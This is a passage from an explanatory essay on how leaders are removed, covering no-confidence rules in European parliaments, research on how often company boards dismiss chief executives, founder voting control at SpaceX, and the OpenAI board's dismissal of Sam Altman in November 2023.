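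Suspension stops an accused leader from destroying evidence, pressuring witnesses or misusing the office while the case is pending. Yoon had already sent troops against the Assembly that was about to accuse him, so leaving him in command would have been reckless. But suspension also punishes people who turn out to be innocent. Abebe recommends reserving it for a late stage and requiring a supermajority, as South Korea does for presidents but not for ministers. Raising the threshold for ministers would have prevented most of the suspensions under Yoon, but it would also have let a minister backed by a third of the Assembly stay in office during an investigation.

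A constitution can also limit the number of impeachment attempts. The Philippines allows only one impeachment proceeding against the same official per year, and one of the justices in Yoon's case called for a limit on repeated motions. Such a limit would have to allow for new evidence. Otherwise a leader's allies could use up the year's attempt on a weak charge.

Written reasons make a decision easier to accept and guide later cases, as the Roh ruling guided those on Park and Yoon. But they take time to write, and they favour charges that can be proved in court. A leader who has lost everyone's confidence may have done nothing that would support such a charge. If a reset is a legitimate reason for removal, the rules should openly allow it, so nobody has to invent an offence or an illness to remove a leader.

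A deadline limits the harm of a long suspension. Bulgaria's Constitutional Court has one month to decide and Angola's whole process must finish within 120 days, while South Korea's 180-day limit is generally treated as advisory. Too short a deadline produces a trial like Fernando Lugo's in Paraguay, where the defence had two hours. The rules must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The defence will stall if the accused then returns to office, and the accusers will stall if the accused is then removed. Ending the suspension while the case continues is a reasonable compromise, except where the accused could use the office to stop the case.

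The threshold should be high enough that removal needs some votes from the leader's own side, but low enough that a loyal minority cannot protect a leader who has done something intolerable. No fixed fraction guarantees this, because party strengths change. A two-thirds threshold required 8 defectors in South Korea in 2024, 17 in the United States in 2021 and none in Peru in 2020. A rule could instead require votes from a share of the leader's party, say a tenth, on top of an overall majority. But party leaders could then expel rebels before the vote, and a president with no party would need a different rule.

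A secret ballot makes it safer for legislators to vote against their party's leader, but the public cannot tell who protected the leader, and bribes are harder to trace. In August 2017, South Africa's Parliament voted by secret ballot on whether to remove President Jacob Zuma. He narrowly survived, but his party could see from the count how many of its members had turned against him. It forced him out six months later.

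## No-confidence votes and the rule that a successor must be named

Jacob Zuma survived a motion of no confidence in August 2017. South Africa's Parliament can also impeach a president, but that takes two thirds of its members and a finding of serious misconduct, a serious violation of the law or inability to do the job. A motion of no confidence needs only a majority and doesn't require any grounds, so Zuma's opponents did not have to prove wrongdoing.

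### Removal without an accusation

Members of parliament can force a government to resign or seek an election because of a scandal, a bad budget or a broken promise to a coalition partner, and they need not agree on the reason.

In a no-confidence vote, nobody has to argue, as the accusers of Clinton and Roh did, that the leader's conduct was serious enough to justify removal. What counts as abuse also differs. Senators who vote along party lines in an impeachment trial seem to be ignoring the evidence, but a no-confidence vote exists to decide which parties govern, so members who vote with their party are mostly using the power as intended.

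A no-confidence vote suits a leader who needs continuing support to do the job. A prime minister who has lost the majority cannot pass a budget, even with proof of good conduct. But nobody establishes whether an accusation is true, and a prime minister removed over a false one has no court to appeal to.

Countries also count the majority differently, as *Investiture and Removal of Governments* (Louwerse, 2024) shows for 29 European democracies. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 48 vote to remove the government, 37 vote to keep it, 10 abstain and 5 stay away. The government would fall in Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands, where only votes for and against count. It would survive in France, Sweden and Greece, where removal takes more than half of all members.

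### When opponents agree only on removal

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, a centrist government holds 40, a left-wing party 31 and a right-wing party 29. Each opposition party values a government of its own at 10, the current government at 5 and a government led by the other opposition party at 0.

In an ordinary no-confidence vote, each party compares the present government with whatever might follow. If the left thinks it has a 60% chance of taking power afterwards and expects the right to win otherwise, removal is worth 6 to it, compared with 5 under the present government. If the right is equally confident about its own chances, the government falls by 60 votes to 40. The two parties cannot both be right, but they can remove the government without settling which of them is wrong.

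Now suppose they must name the next prime minister in the same vote. The left's candidate gets 31 votes and the right's gets 29, because each party prefers the present government to the other's candidate. The government survives even though 60 members oppose it. If the two parties found a compromise candidate worth 6 to each of them, that person would win with 60 votes.

This second procedure is a constructive vote of no confidence, which removes a head of government only by electing a named successor at the same time. It prevents two hostile minorities from creating a vacancy that neither can fill. It also leaves in office a government that the same 60 members can defeat on every bill.

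### Germany after Weimar

Under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, the chancellor had to resign if parliament withdrew its confidence, and parliament did not have to propose a replacement. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists, who were violent enemies, together held 319 of 608 seats. That September, parliament passed a Communist motion against Chancellor Franz von Papen by 512 votes to 42. Papen had already obtained an order dissolving parliament, and his government treated the vote as void.

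West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was written to stop such purely negative majorities. Article 67 allows parliament to express its lack of confidence in a chancellor "only by electing a successor" (translation quoted in Hazan's *Legislative Coalition Breaking*, 2015). The successor needs a majority of all members, and at least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote.

The rule dealt with only part of Weimar's problem. Many of its governments fell because their coalitions broke up. No voting rule in parliament would have saved Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who resigned in May 1932 because President Paul von Hindenburg had stopped backing him.

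West German parties used Article 67 twice. In April 1972 the conservative leader Rainer Barzel tried to replace Willy Brandt, whose treaties with the communist East had driven several members out of his coalition. Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247. The ballot was secret, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one conservative member to withhold his vote.

Brandt had survived, but he could not govern. The next day parliament split 247 to 247 on his budget, so it failed. In September he asked for a vote of confidence and deliberately lost it, which let the president call an election. Brandt's coalition won comfortably.

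The second attempt, in 1982, succeeded. The Free Democrats, a small liberal party, left Helmut Schmidt's government and agreed a programme with Helmut Kohl's conservatives. On 1 October parliament elected Kohl by 256 votes to 235, and he took office the same day. But the Free Democrats had campaigned in 1980 on a promise to keep Schmidt, so many voters felt cheated. Kohl was already the lawful chancellor, but he evidently thought he needed the voters' approval as well. In December he deliberately lost a confidence vote to bring about an election, which he won in March 1983.

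### Spain in 2018

On 24 May 2018 a Spanish court convicted businessmen and former officials of the governing People's Party in a large corruption case, and ordered the party to repay money. Mariano Rajoy, the prime minister, was not a defendant. Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist leader, filed a no-confidence motion the next day. The motion needed only votes, whereas an impeachment might have depended on what Rajoy knew.

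Spain's constitution also requires a no-confidence motion to name a successor. A tenth of the deputies must sign the motion, and parliament cannot vote on it for five days. When Pedro Sánchez sought to replace Mariano Rajoy as prime minister in 2018, his party had only 84 of the 350 seats, so he used those days to win over Catalan and Basque parties. The Basque Nationalist Party, whose five votes he needed, had supported Rajoy's budget only a week earlier. Sánchez promised to keep that budget, which contained money for the Basque Country, and the party switched. On 1 June he won by 180 votes to 169.

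Removing Rajoy took a week, compared with almost four months for South Korea's Yoon. But the 180 deputies who voted him out had agreed on little except that Sánchez was better. In February 2019 the Catalan parties helped to defeat Sánchez's first budget, and he called an election. A constructive vote guarantees only that a majority accepts the successor on the day, and that majority may not last until the first difficult bill.

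### France without an agreed replacement

French deputies can remove a prime minister without naming a successor, and the president chooses the next one. After the election of July 2024, the left, the centre and the far right each had a large bloc of seats, but none had a majority. In December, the conservative prime minister, Michel Barnier, used Article 49.3 of the constitution to push through the social security budget. Under that article, a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly votes the government out. On 4 December the left and the far right together did so, with 331 votes when 288 were enough. It was the first successful no-confidence motion since 1962.

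Neither bloc would have accepted a prime minister from the other. President Emmanuel Macron took nine days to appoint François Bayrou, a centrist, and France began 2025 without a budget. In September Bayrou called a confidence vote on his plan to cut the deficit and lost it by 364 to 194.

Bayrou's decision was unusual because prime ministers normally call confidence votes when they expect to win. According to Bromo's *The Executive Trump Card*, governments lost only 14 of the 593 confidence votes they called between 1945 and 2021, about 2%. Within a day, Macron replaced Bayrou with Sébastien Lecornu, who resigned after 27 days and returned to office four days later.

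A rule that makes removal harder is safer where the leader can do little without a majority. In France, requiring deputies to name a successor without also changing Article 49.3 would have been dangerous. Barnier could have enacted a budget that 331 deputies opposed, because they could not have agreed on his successor. German chancellors have no comparable way to pass an ordinary budget.

Removing a government often changes less than it seems to, even where a new one forms quickly. Pedrazzani and Zucchini (2023), in *Dying, surviving death, and reincarnating*, studied 17 Western European countries from 1946 to 2021 and found that when one government replaced another between elections, the new one usually gave most ministries to the same parties as before. Italy's Giuseppe Conte resigned in August 2019 after a coalition partner tabled a no-confidence motion against him, and two weeks later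 he was prime minister again with a different partner.

### How often motions succeed, and why parties bring losing ones

*Unsuccessful Success?* (Williams 2011) reports that only about 5% of no-confidence motions in advanced parliamentary democracies since 1960 have brought down a government. But that figure leaves out deterrence, and Hazan and Tuttnauer point out that parliamentary systems work mainly through the anticipation of a vote.

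Williams wanted to know why opposition parties keep bringing motions they expect to lose. He collected data on 236 elections in 20 countries from 1960 to 2008. Of these elections, 97 followed a term with at least one motion. He used regression to relate each party's gain or loss of votes to the number of motions, allowing for economic growth, the party's previous result and whether the government had a majority.

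Williams's supplementary analysis leaves out motions that succeeded and triggered an early election. In that analysis, each motion was associated with a loss of 0.09 percentage points for a governing party and 0.11 points for opposition parties that had not proposed it. The proposer did 0.30 points better than those other opposition parties, for a net gain of about 0.19 points. A party that brought five hopeless motions in one term might therefore gain about a point. The proposer's advantage over other opposition parties was larger where fewer parties competed. In a version that also accounted for how soon before the election the motions took place, the advantage was 0.56 points with three main parties and 0.15 with five.

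These are small effects, and motions may not have caused all of them. Parties choose when to bring motions, and are likely to do so when a government is already losing support. The model also accounts for less than 2% of the variation in opposition parties' results. Still, the effects make the behaviour understandable, because a motion that takes little effort and attracts a day of publicity is worth bringing even with no chance of success, as a hopeless impeachment can be.

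### Whether the constructive rule makes governments last longer

Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson, in *Government Termination and Government Stability*, proposed comparing countries that have the constructive rule with countries that have the ordinary one. They hypothesized that governments under the constructive rule would complete their terms more often and change coalition partners less. They also warned that a stable government is not necessarily an effective one.

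Improta (2022), in *L'elisir di lunga vita?*, tested a similar idea with survival analysis, which estimates how likely a government still in office is to fall at each point in its life. The constructive rule helped governments survive by making endings that politicians chose less likely, but it had no effect on other endings.

It is hard to isolate the rule's effect by comparing countries, because few have it and most of those adopted it as they left dictatorship, along with many other new institutions. Other rules can also easily outweigh it. Israel adopted a full constructive vote in 2014, then held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022. Its parliament can still dissolve itself by majority vote, so parties that cannot agree on a new prime minister can agree to hold an election instead.

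*Reconsidering Constructive Non-Confidence for Canada*, a review of six European countries, concludes that the rule makes parliaments more stable but strengthens the executive and makes changes of government between elections less legitimate. Kohl's decision to seek an early election fits the last point. Voters may resent a new leader they did not choose, even if the handover is orderly.

### The European Parliament's high threshold

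The European Parliament can remove the whole European Commission, the EU's executive, but it needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. It has never reached that threshold, though the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned in 1999.

That January, amid allegations of fraud and favouritism, 232 members voted to remove Santer's Commission and 293 voted to keep it. Parliament also had a committee of independent experts investigate. The committee's report, published on 15 March, found that hardly anyone in the Commission was willing to take responsibility. The Socialists, who had helped save the Commission in January, withdrew their support, and the commissioners resigned that night before Parliament could vote again. Most stayed on as caretakers until September because the member states and Parliament still had to choose and approve replacements.

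Motions have become much more common. Parliament voted on four in the two years after the 2024 election, compared with nine between 1979 and 2024, according to Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026). The first of the four, in July 2025, failed by 175 votes to 360, with 18 abstentions. In October the right-wing Patriots for Europe and the socialist group The Left each brought a motion against the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and both failed on the same day.

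Von der Leyen would have survived the July 2025 motion even without the two-thirds rule, because her opponents were far short of a simple majority. Santer would also have survived the January 1999 motion without it. The change in 1999 came from new information, supplied by investigators whom neither side controlled. The result in July 2025 was never in doubt, but the debate exposed growing discontent within von der Leyen's own coalition (Trubić Macan, 2025, *Von der Leyen preživjela glasanje o povjerenju*). If the same groups keep bringing motions, however, members may start to treat them as routine and pay less attention to a serious one.

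### Dissolution, limits on motions and waiting periods

The threat of an election makes legislators hesitate to bring down a government, because they may lose their own seats. When French deputies brought down Georges Pompidou's government in 1962, President Charles de Gaulle dissolved the Assembly, and his supporters won the election. Macron could not do the same in December 2024, because the constitution bars a second dissolution within a year of the election that follows the first. Deputies could therefore remove Barnier without risking their seats.

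But a leader who can dissolve parliament at any time can also use that power to escape removal, as Papen tried to do in 1932. Spain's constitution forbids the prime minister to seek a dissolution while a motion is pending. This rule suits a constructive vote because parliament is about to choose a successor and does not need an election to find one.

Several parliaments also limit how often members can propose no-confidence motions. In Spain, deputies who sign a failed motion cannot sign another in the same parliamentary session. In Poland, a motion needs the support of 46 of the 460 deputies, and the next must wait three months unless 115 deputies support it. The European Parliament raises its requirement from a tenth of its members to a fifth for two months after a vote. The Polish and European rules are better than a flat ban because they stop a small group from proposing motion after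 motion but allow a second attempt if new evidence brings in more members.

A waiting period between the motion and the vote prevents members from removing a government in a moment of anger, or because some of its supporters are away. According to Hazan, Germany requires at least two days, Spain five and Poland seven. In Spain the wait made removal possible by giving Sánchez time to negotiate. The wait also gives the incumbent time to bargain, offer jobs or put pressure on wavering members. This is usually acceptable for a parliament that meets in public, but it would not be if the leader could use a week in office to destroy records or copy something irreplaceable.

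### Leaders who can neither govern nor be replaced

The most serious objection to the constructive rule is that it keeps powerless governments in office. In Spain, for example, Sánchez governed through 2024 and 2025 on the 2023 budget because he could not get parliament to approve a new one. The conservative opposition could not replace him because it would have needed votes from both the far-right party Vox and Catalan or Basque nationalists, who refuse to work with Vox.

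When Germany's parliament cannot agree on a new chancellor, the sitting chancellor can open the way to an early election by calling a confidence vote and losing it. Olaf Scholz lost his majority when his coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024. He first planned a confidence vote for January, but moved it to 16 December under pressure from the opposition. He lost, as he intended, and Germany held an election in February. If he had refused to call the vote, parliament could have removed him only by agreeing on a successor.

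The objection is partly unfair, because the rule does not create the deadlock. France removed two prime ministers in ten months under the ordinary rule, and each successor faced the same divided Assembly. The constructive rule keeps the incumbent in place during the deadlock, which is better only if the incumbent would do less harm than a vacancy. It is tolerable to keep a tired government with no budget for a few months, but not a leader who is abusing the office.

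Belgium's constitution deals better than Germany's with opponents who agree only on removing the government. If a majority of all members names a successor, the government must resign. If the same majority votes no confidence without naming anyone, the king may dissolve parliament. Opponents who can't agree on a successor can therefore still end the deadlock, but only through an election.

### What has to be ready before a removal

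If a company board dismisses a chief executive and nobody acceptable takes over, it cannot call an election, and staff and investors may well turn back to the person it dismissed. OpenAI's board, for example, appointed two interim chief executives in three days in November 2023.

Israel's procedure is a useful model of what to prepare. A party that brings a no-confidence motion must submit the new government's basic guidelines and a list of its ministers and their ministries. According to The Times of Israel's *How constructive no-confidence votes could lead to government’s replacement*, the prospective prime minister signs the document and every proposed minister consents to it. The successors have therefore agreed to serve before anyone votes.

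A board could ask for the same things on a smaller scale. The successor should have agreed in writing to serve and know the reasons for the removal and the likely reaction to it. The directors should all have agreed on that person, since a majority for dismissal can be split over the successor, as the 60 votes were in the imaginary parliament. They also need a plan for the first day, covering who controls the bank accounts and computer systems, who speaks to staff, investors and regulators, and which of the old leader's commitments will stand. Sánchez won his majority partly by promising to keep his opponent's budget, and a new chief executive may similarly need to promise that pay and current projects are safe.

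Preparing all this in secret is difficult, because a candidate who hears of the plan might warn the incumbent or have a personal interest in the removal. A board can reduce the risk by always having an emergency successor, as it would in case the chief executive fell ill, and renewing that person's consent every year. But someone who has agreed to stand in during an illness may refuse to replace a popular colleague whom the board has dismissed, so the directors should ask about both situations.

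## How boards and shareholders remove company leaders

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive in one meeting, without proving misconduct or holding a public vote. They seldom do, though the measured rate depends on what counts as a dismissal.

### Two powers in Delaware law

Delaware's corporation law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large US companies. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024) puts the board in charge of a company's business. A chief executive has authority only because the board has delegated it, so directors need no grounds to take it back. An employment contract may distinguish dismissal "for cause" from other dismissals, but the distinction usually affects only severance pay.

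Under Section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors "with or without cause", as K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Confirms that the Removal of Directors Serving on Unclassified Boards* (2016) explains. Directors cannot remove one another, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A chief executive who is also a director can therefore lose the job and still attend board meetings, unless a contract requires resignation from both posts.

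The main exception to section 141(k) is the staggered board, on which only some of the directors, typically a third, face election each year. Shareholders can remove members of such a board only for cause, unless the company's charter says otherwise. Annual meetings can be 13 months apart, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016), so an investor who wants to replace most of a staggered board may have to win two elections more than a year apart. A narrower exception protects directors elected by cumulative voting, which lets minority shareholders concentrate their votes on one candidate.

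Some companies have tried to extend these protections. VAALCO, an oil company, insisted that its shareholders needed cause to remove directors, although its board was not staggered. Nutrisystem's directors adopted a bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove any of them. Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected both attempts (JD Supra describes the Nutrisystem ruling). Directors therefore cannot use a bylaw to give themselves the supermajority protection that a US president has.

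### How rarely boards dismiss anyone

About 2% of chief executives at large US companies are dismissed each year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) asked why boards act so rarely. He examined departures from 1970 to 2006 at companies on Forbes magazine's annual pay list and used newspaper reports to identify dismissals. He generally assumed that the board had forced a departure unless illness, death or a new job explained it.

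Taylor then built a model in which a board is initially unsure how able its new chief executive is. Each year it sees the company's profits relative to its industry and other signs, such as market share, and revises its estimate. It dismisses the chief executive when the expected gain from an untried replacement exceeds the cost of the change. Taylor could not observe what directors think a dismissal costs, so he looked for the cost that would make the model's boards dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards do.

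Boards behaved as if dismissing a chief executive cost at least $200 million. Taylor gave fuller figures in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), which put this perceived cost at about $1.3 billion. Severance, recruitment and disruption accounted for only $300 million. He attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning burdens that fall on directors but not shareholders, such as stress or the loss of an ally. Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year. Roughly speaking, 13 boards in 100 would gain more than $300 million from replacing their chief executive, but only two would gain more than $1.3 billion.

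Directors can also lose their seats. After the board of the computer company HP forced out Mark Hurd over ethics violations, his successor and a new chair asked directors to volunteer to resign, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011).

The $1 billion is what remains after Taylor subtracts the costs he can estimate, so it also includes any errors in the model. If real boards learn more slowly than those in the model, some apparent loyalty is ignorance. Entrenchment was also close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors there care more about their public reputations. Shareholders may also knowingly accept some entrenchment to attract a talented chief executive.

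### Departures that nobody calls dismissals

Boards and chief executives usually prefer a departure to look voluntary. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) therefore ignored whether departures were labelled forced or voluntary, and estimated how many would not have happened if the company had done well. They studied 2,727 departures at US companies between 1993 and 2011.

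They assumed that departures at the best-performing companies had nothing to do with poor performance. Any higher rate elsewhere must then be due to worse performance:

rate caused by poor performance = (total rate − rate at the best performers) ÷ (1 − rate at the best performers)

In the worst-performing tenth of companies, 18.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 7.7% in the best tenth. The formula gives (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ 0.923, or about 12%. Dividing by 0.923, the share who stayed in the best tenth, allows for chief executives who would have left that year anyway.

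Across all companies, this method estimates that poor performance caused 4.4% of chief executives to leave each year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some departures caused by poor performance even at the best performers, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures. Under the usual labels, only 2.8% of chief executives a year were counted as forced out. That labelled rate has changed little, and was about 3% among listed North American companies between 1995 and 2019.

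The labels miss so many cases because they rely heavily on age. The standard method tends to treat anyone who leaves at 60 or older as retiring, even after three years of terrible performance. This also makes long-serving chief executives look almost impossible to dismiss. The yearly rate of departures labelled as forced falls from 4.6% in the second year of tenure to 1.0% after 16 years, while the rate of departures caused by poor performance falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Larcker and Tayan (2020), in *You're never too old to be fired*, recommend scoring the pressure behind each departure from 0 to 10 instead of sorting departures into two groups.

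Jenter and Lewellen's figures include chief executives who left without pressure from the board, so they are not a count of dismissals. But a chief executive who retires because the directors have lost patience has in effect been removed, so the true rate at which boards remove chief executives is probably well above 2%.

Directors still get little practice. At a dismissal rate of 2% a year, a director who serves on one board for ten years has an 18% chance of taking part in a dismissal. At 6.4%, the chance is 48%. But many directors sit on several boards and can bring experience from one company to another, unlike legislators who might have to impeach a president.

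This evidence is less reassuring about whether boards would remove a leader for recklessness. Jenter and Lewellen found that corporate misconduct was followed by more departures linked to poor performance, but not by more of other kinds. A scandal seems to make directors less patient with a weak share price, but it may add little risk for a chief executive whose company is doing well. HP, however, had been doing well when its board forced out Hurd.

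Founders left after poor performance about as often as other chief executives, but they left much less often for other reasons. Founders may be reluctant to retire from a successful company, or boards may find it hard to remove them for anything except poor performance. The second explanation would matter for AI developers, many of which are still run by founders, because rushing out a dangerous model could raise the share price for months before anyone saw the harm.

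### Learning about the chief executive from the chief executive

Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. Managers choose what goes into the reports directors read, and the chief executive supervises those managers. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and officers' reports, which gives them little legal reason to look further.

Jenter and Lewellen's findings suggest that directors learn slowly. Boards gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight of the previous year's, and mostly ignored anything older. New results affected their decisions about a chief executive as much after ten years as after two. If a chief executive's ability were fixed, as in Taylor's model, each year's results would be equally informative, and each new result would change the board's opinion less than the last. Possible explanations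 for the difference are that the demands of the job change quickly or that boards never form a firm view.

More reports do not help a board if the chief executive filters them. Suppose a careful chief executive has a serious safety problem in one quarter out of ten and always reports it, while a reckless one has a problem in five quarters out of ten but reports only one problem in five. The board hears about a problem in one quarter out of ten either way, so it could not tell the two apart even after twenty years of reports.

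Now suppose the directors have a separate source that uncovers 25% of hidden problems. The reckless chief executive hides a problem in 40% of quarters, so the board discovers a hidden problem in 10% of quarters. Over two years, it has a 57% chance of discovering at least one. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise that to 79%. A single discovery is strong evidence that the chief executive is reckless, because a careful one hides nothing.

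Employees are often the best source of information for a board deciding whether to remove a leader. US law already requires the audit committee of a listed company to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, and a board could set up a similar channel for safety complaints. But an engineer who uses it risks their career, and may own shares that would fall if the complaint led to the leader's dismissal. Some complaints will come from people with grudges, so the directors need someone outside management to check whether complaints are true.

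Boards can hire their own lawyers to investigate a chief executive, since the company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. Outside lawyers can interview staff and read internal messages. But boards tend to hire them only after they suspect something, and a sudden request for the chief executive's emails reveals their suspicion.

Outside evaluators, such as those Anthropic has embedded, can test AI models without relying on management's account of the results. If they report directly to the board, directors can compare their findings with what the chief executive said. But management often negotiates what evaluators may see, and testing a model does not uncover a concealed business deal.

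Many boards also hold executive sessions, which are meetings without managers. A director with private doubts may discover there that others share them. If the board holds a session at every meeting, the chief executive has no reason to be alarmed by one. The sessions produce no new facts, though, so if the directors have all read the same misleading report, meeting alone won't correct it.

The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) proposes another safeguard for companies whose chief executive also chairs the board. A lead independent director would approve the board's agendas and the information it receives. The director could send back a report that lacked detail, but wouldn't know to ask for a document that nobody had mentioned.

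### When the leader holds the votes

Good information is of little use to directors if the chief executive can dismiss them. Many technology companies have two classes of shares, with ten votes per share for founders and one for the public. A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else once those shares exceed one eleventh of the total, or about 9% of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could still dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with directors who would reinstate him, so the dismissal would last only if he accepted it.

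The rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Under the charter described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk holds most of those shares, and even a unanimous board could not dismiss him. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who called this arrangement "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

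By August 2026, after SpaceX had sold shares to the public, Musk owned 48.4% of the company and controlled more than 82% of the votes, according to Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX*. A merger with Tesla could change those figures, but the two companies had not agreed on terms by early December (EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled*, 2026).

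Lawsuits are a poor substitute for the power to remove leaders. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws let shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of the shares. A 3% stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price.

Supporters of founder control argue that it frees a leader from investors who want quick profits. A founder with secure control could delay a dangerous model for a year despite complaints, but the same control would protect a founder who released it. Musk's chance of removal, p in the deterrence condition, is practically zero unless he votes against himself or gives up his Class B majority. Regulators, customers and employees can still pressure him, but they cannot appoint a successor.

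### A board with no owners behind it

In an ordinary company, shareholders give the board's decisions weight. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that the investors who fund a start-up usually take seats on its board and often hold most of the votes. If that board dismisses a founder, employees know that the investors probably agree, and the founder cannot easily appeal to shareholders to overrule the directors.

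A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve a stated purpose and often choose their own successors. The people it is meant to benefit may number in the billions, but they have no vote and no way to show support for the board during a crisis. A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose in court, but a lawsuit takes months, which is too slow when a staff revolt can succeed in days.

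The problem is worse when the nonprofit controls a valuable business, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Suppose a dismissal would cost each employee $500,000 in lost share value but slightly reduce a risk to everyone in the world. Each employee would have a strong reason to sign a petition against it, while hardly any member of the public would have enough at stake to organise one in its favour. Investors also stand to lose money, and they can offer the dismissed leader a new company and the staff new jobs.

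Shareholders might not be better allies for a board worried about safety. They might support removing a chief executive who lost money, but vote out directors who removed one for taking profitable risks. A nonprofit board has no shareholders to vote it out, so it can more easily make an unpopular decision, but it is also more likely to lack allies afterwards.

Directors can address this before a crisis by telling senior staff and major investors what conduct would lead the board to dismiss the chief executive, and asking them to accept those terms when they join or invest. Paying employees more in cash and less in shares would also reduce what they lose if the chief executive leaves, although a company competing for scarce engineers may find that expensive.

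## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, without first telling staff or investors of their plans. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back.

Much of what the public knows about these events comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against it in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned most of the participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony in spring 2026. The main witnesses all had a personal stake. Musk wanted Altman removed, so Altman was defending his job, and the former directors were defending their decision to dismiss him. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides. He held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when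 he testified at the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

### A year of doubts

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer service Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

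Complaints about Altman's management went back at least to September 2022. That month Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a list of them and apparently gave it to him, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She described constant panic and shifting priorities. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board first. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

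Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published sworn testimony in which McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to Altman's dismissal. One was the release of ChatGPT, and four others concerned safety. Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board. He had said that the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models, had approved three changes to GPT-4. (Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.) He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review. He had also misreported the legal department's advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. In the sixth incident, Altman had wrongly claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

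Toner had other complaints about Altman. The directors discovered that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in the company. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. In April 2023, Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner testified that the conflict did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to want D'Angelo gone because he had become a more active overseer.

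Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He thought it impossible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", as he put it in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025). In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, a motion to remove him would have had only three of six votes, one short of a majority.

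### The 52-page memo

That autumn Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and then to the other independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

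Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman had once led, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap. He also never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion about GPT-4 Turbo Altman had allegedly misrepresented. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of contacting them. He testified that speaking to the people he had named "didn't occur to me", and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

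### Five days in November

On 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another. The four directors told Altman on a video call the next day.

The directors wrote in the public announcement that they had followed "a deliberative review process" and found Altman not consistently candid, but they gave no examples. OpenAI said it expected a "seamless transition" to Murati and that Brockman would stay in his job, but he quit.

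Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and senior executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, which would defeat its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a charity's directors serve its purpose. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think this was such a case. Employees heard about the remark and quoted it against the board.

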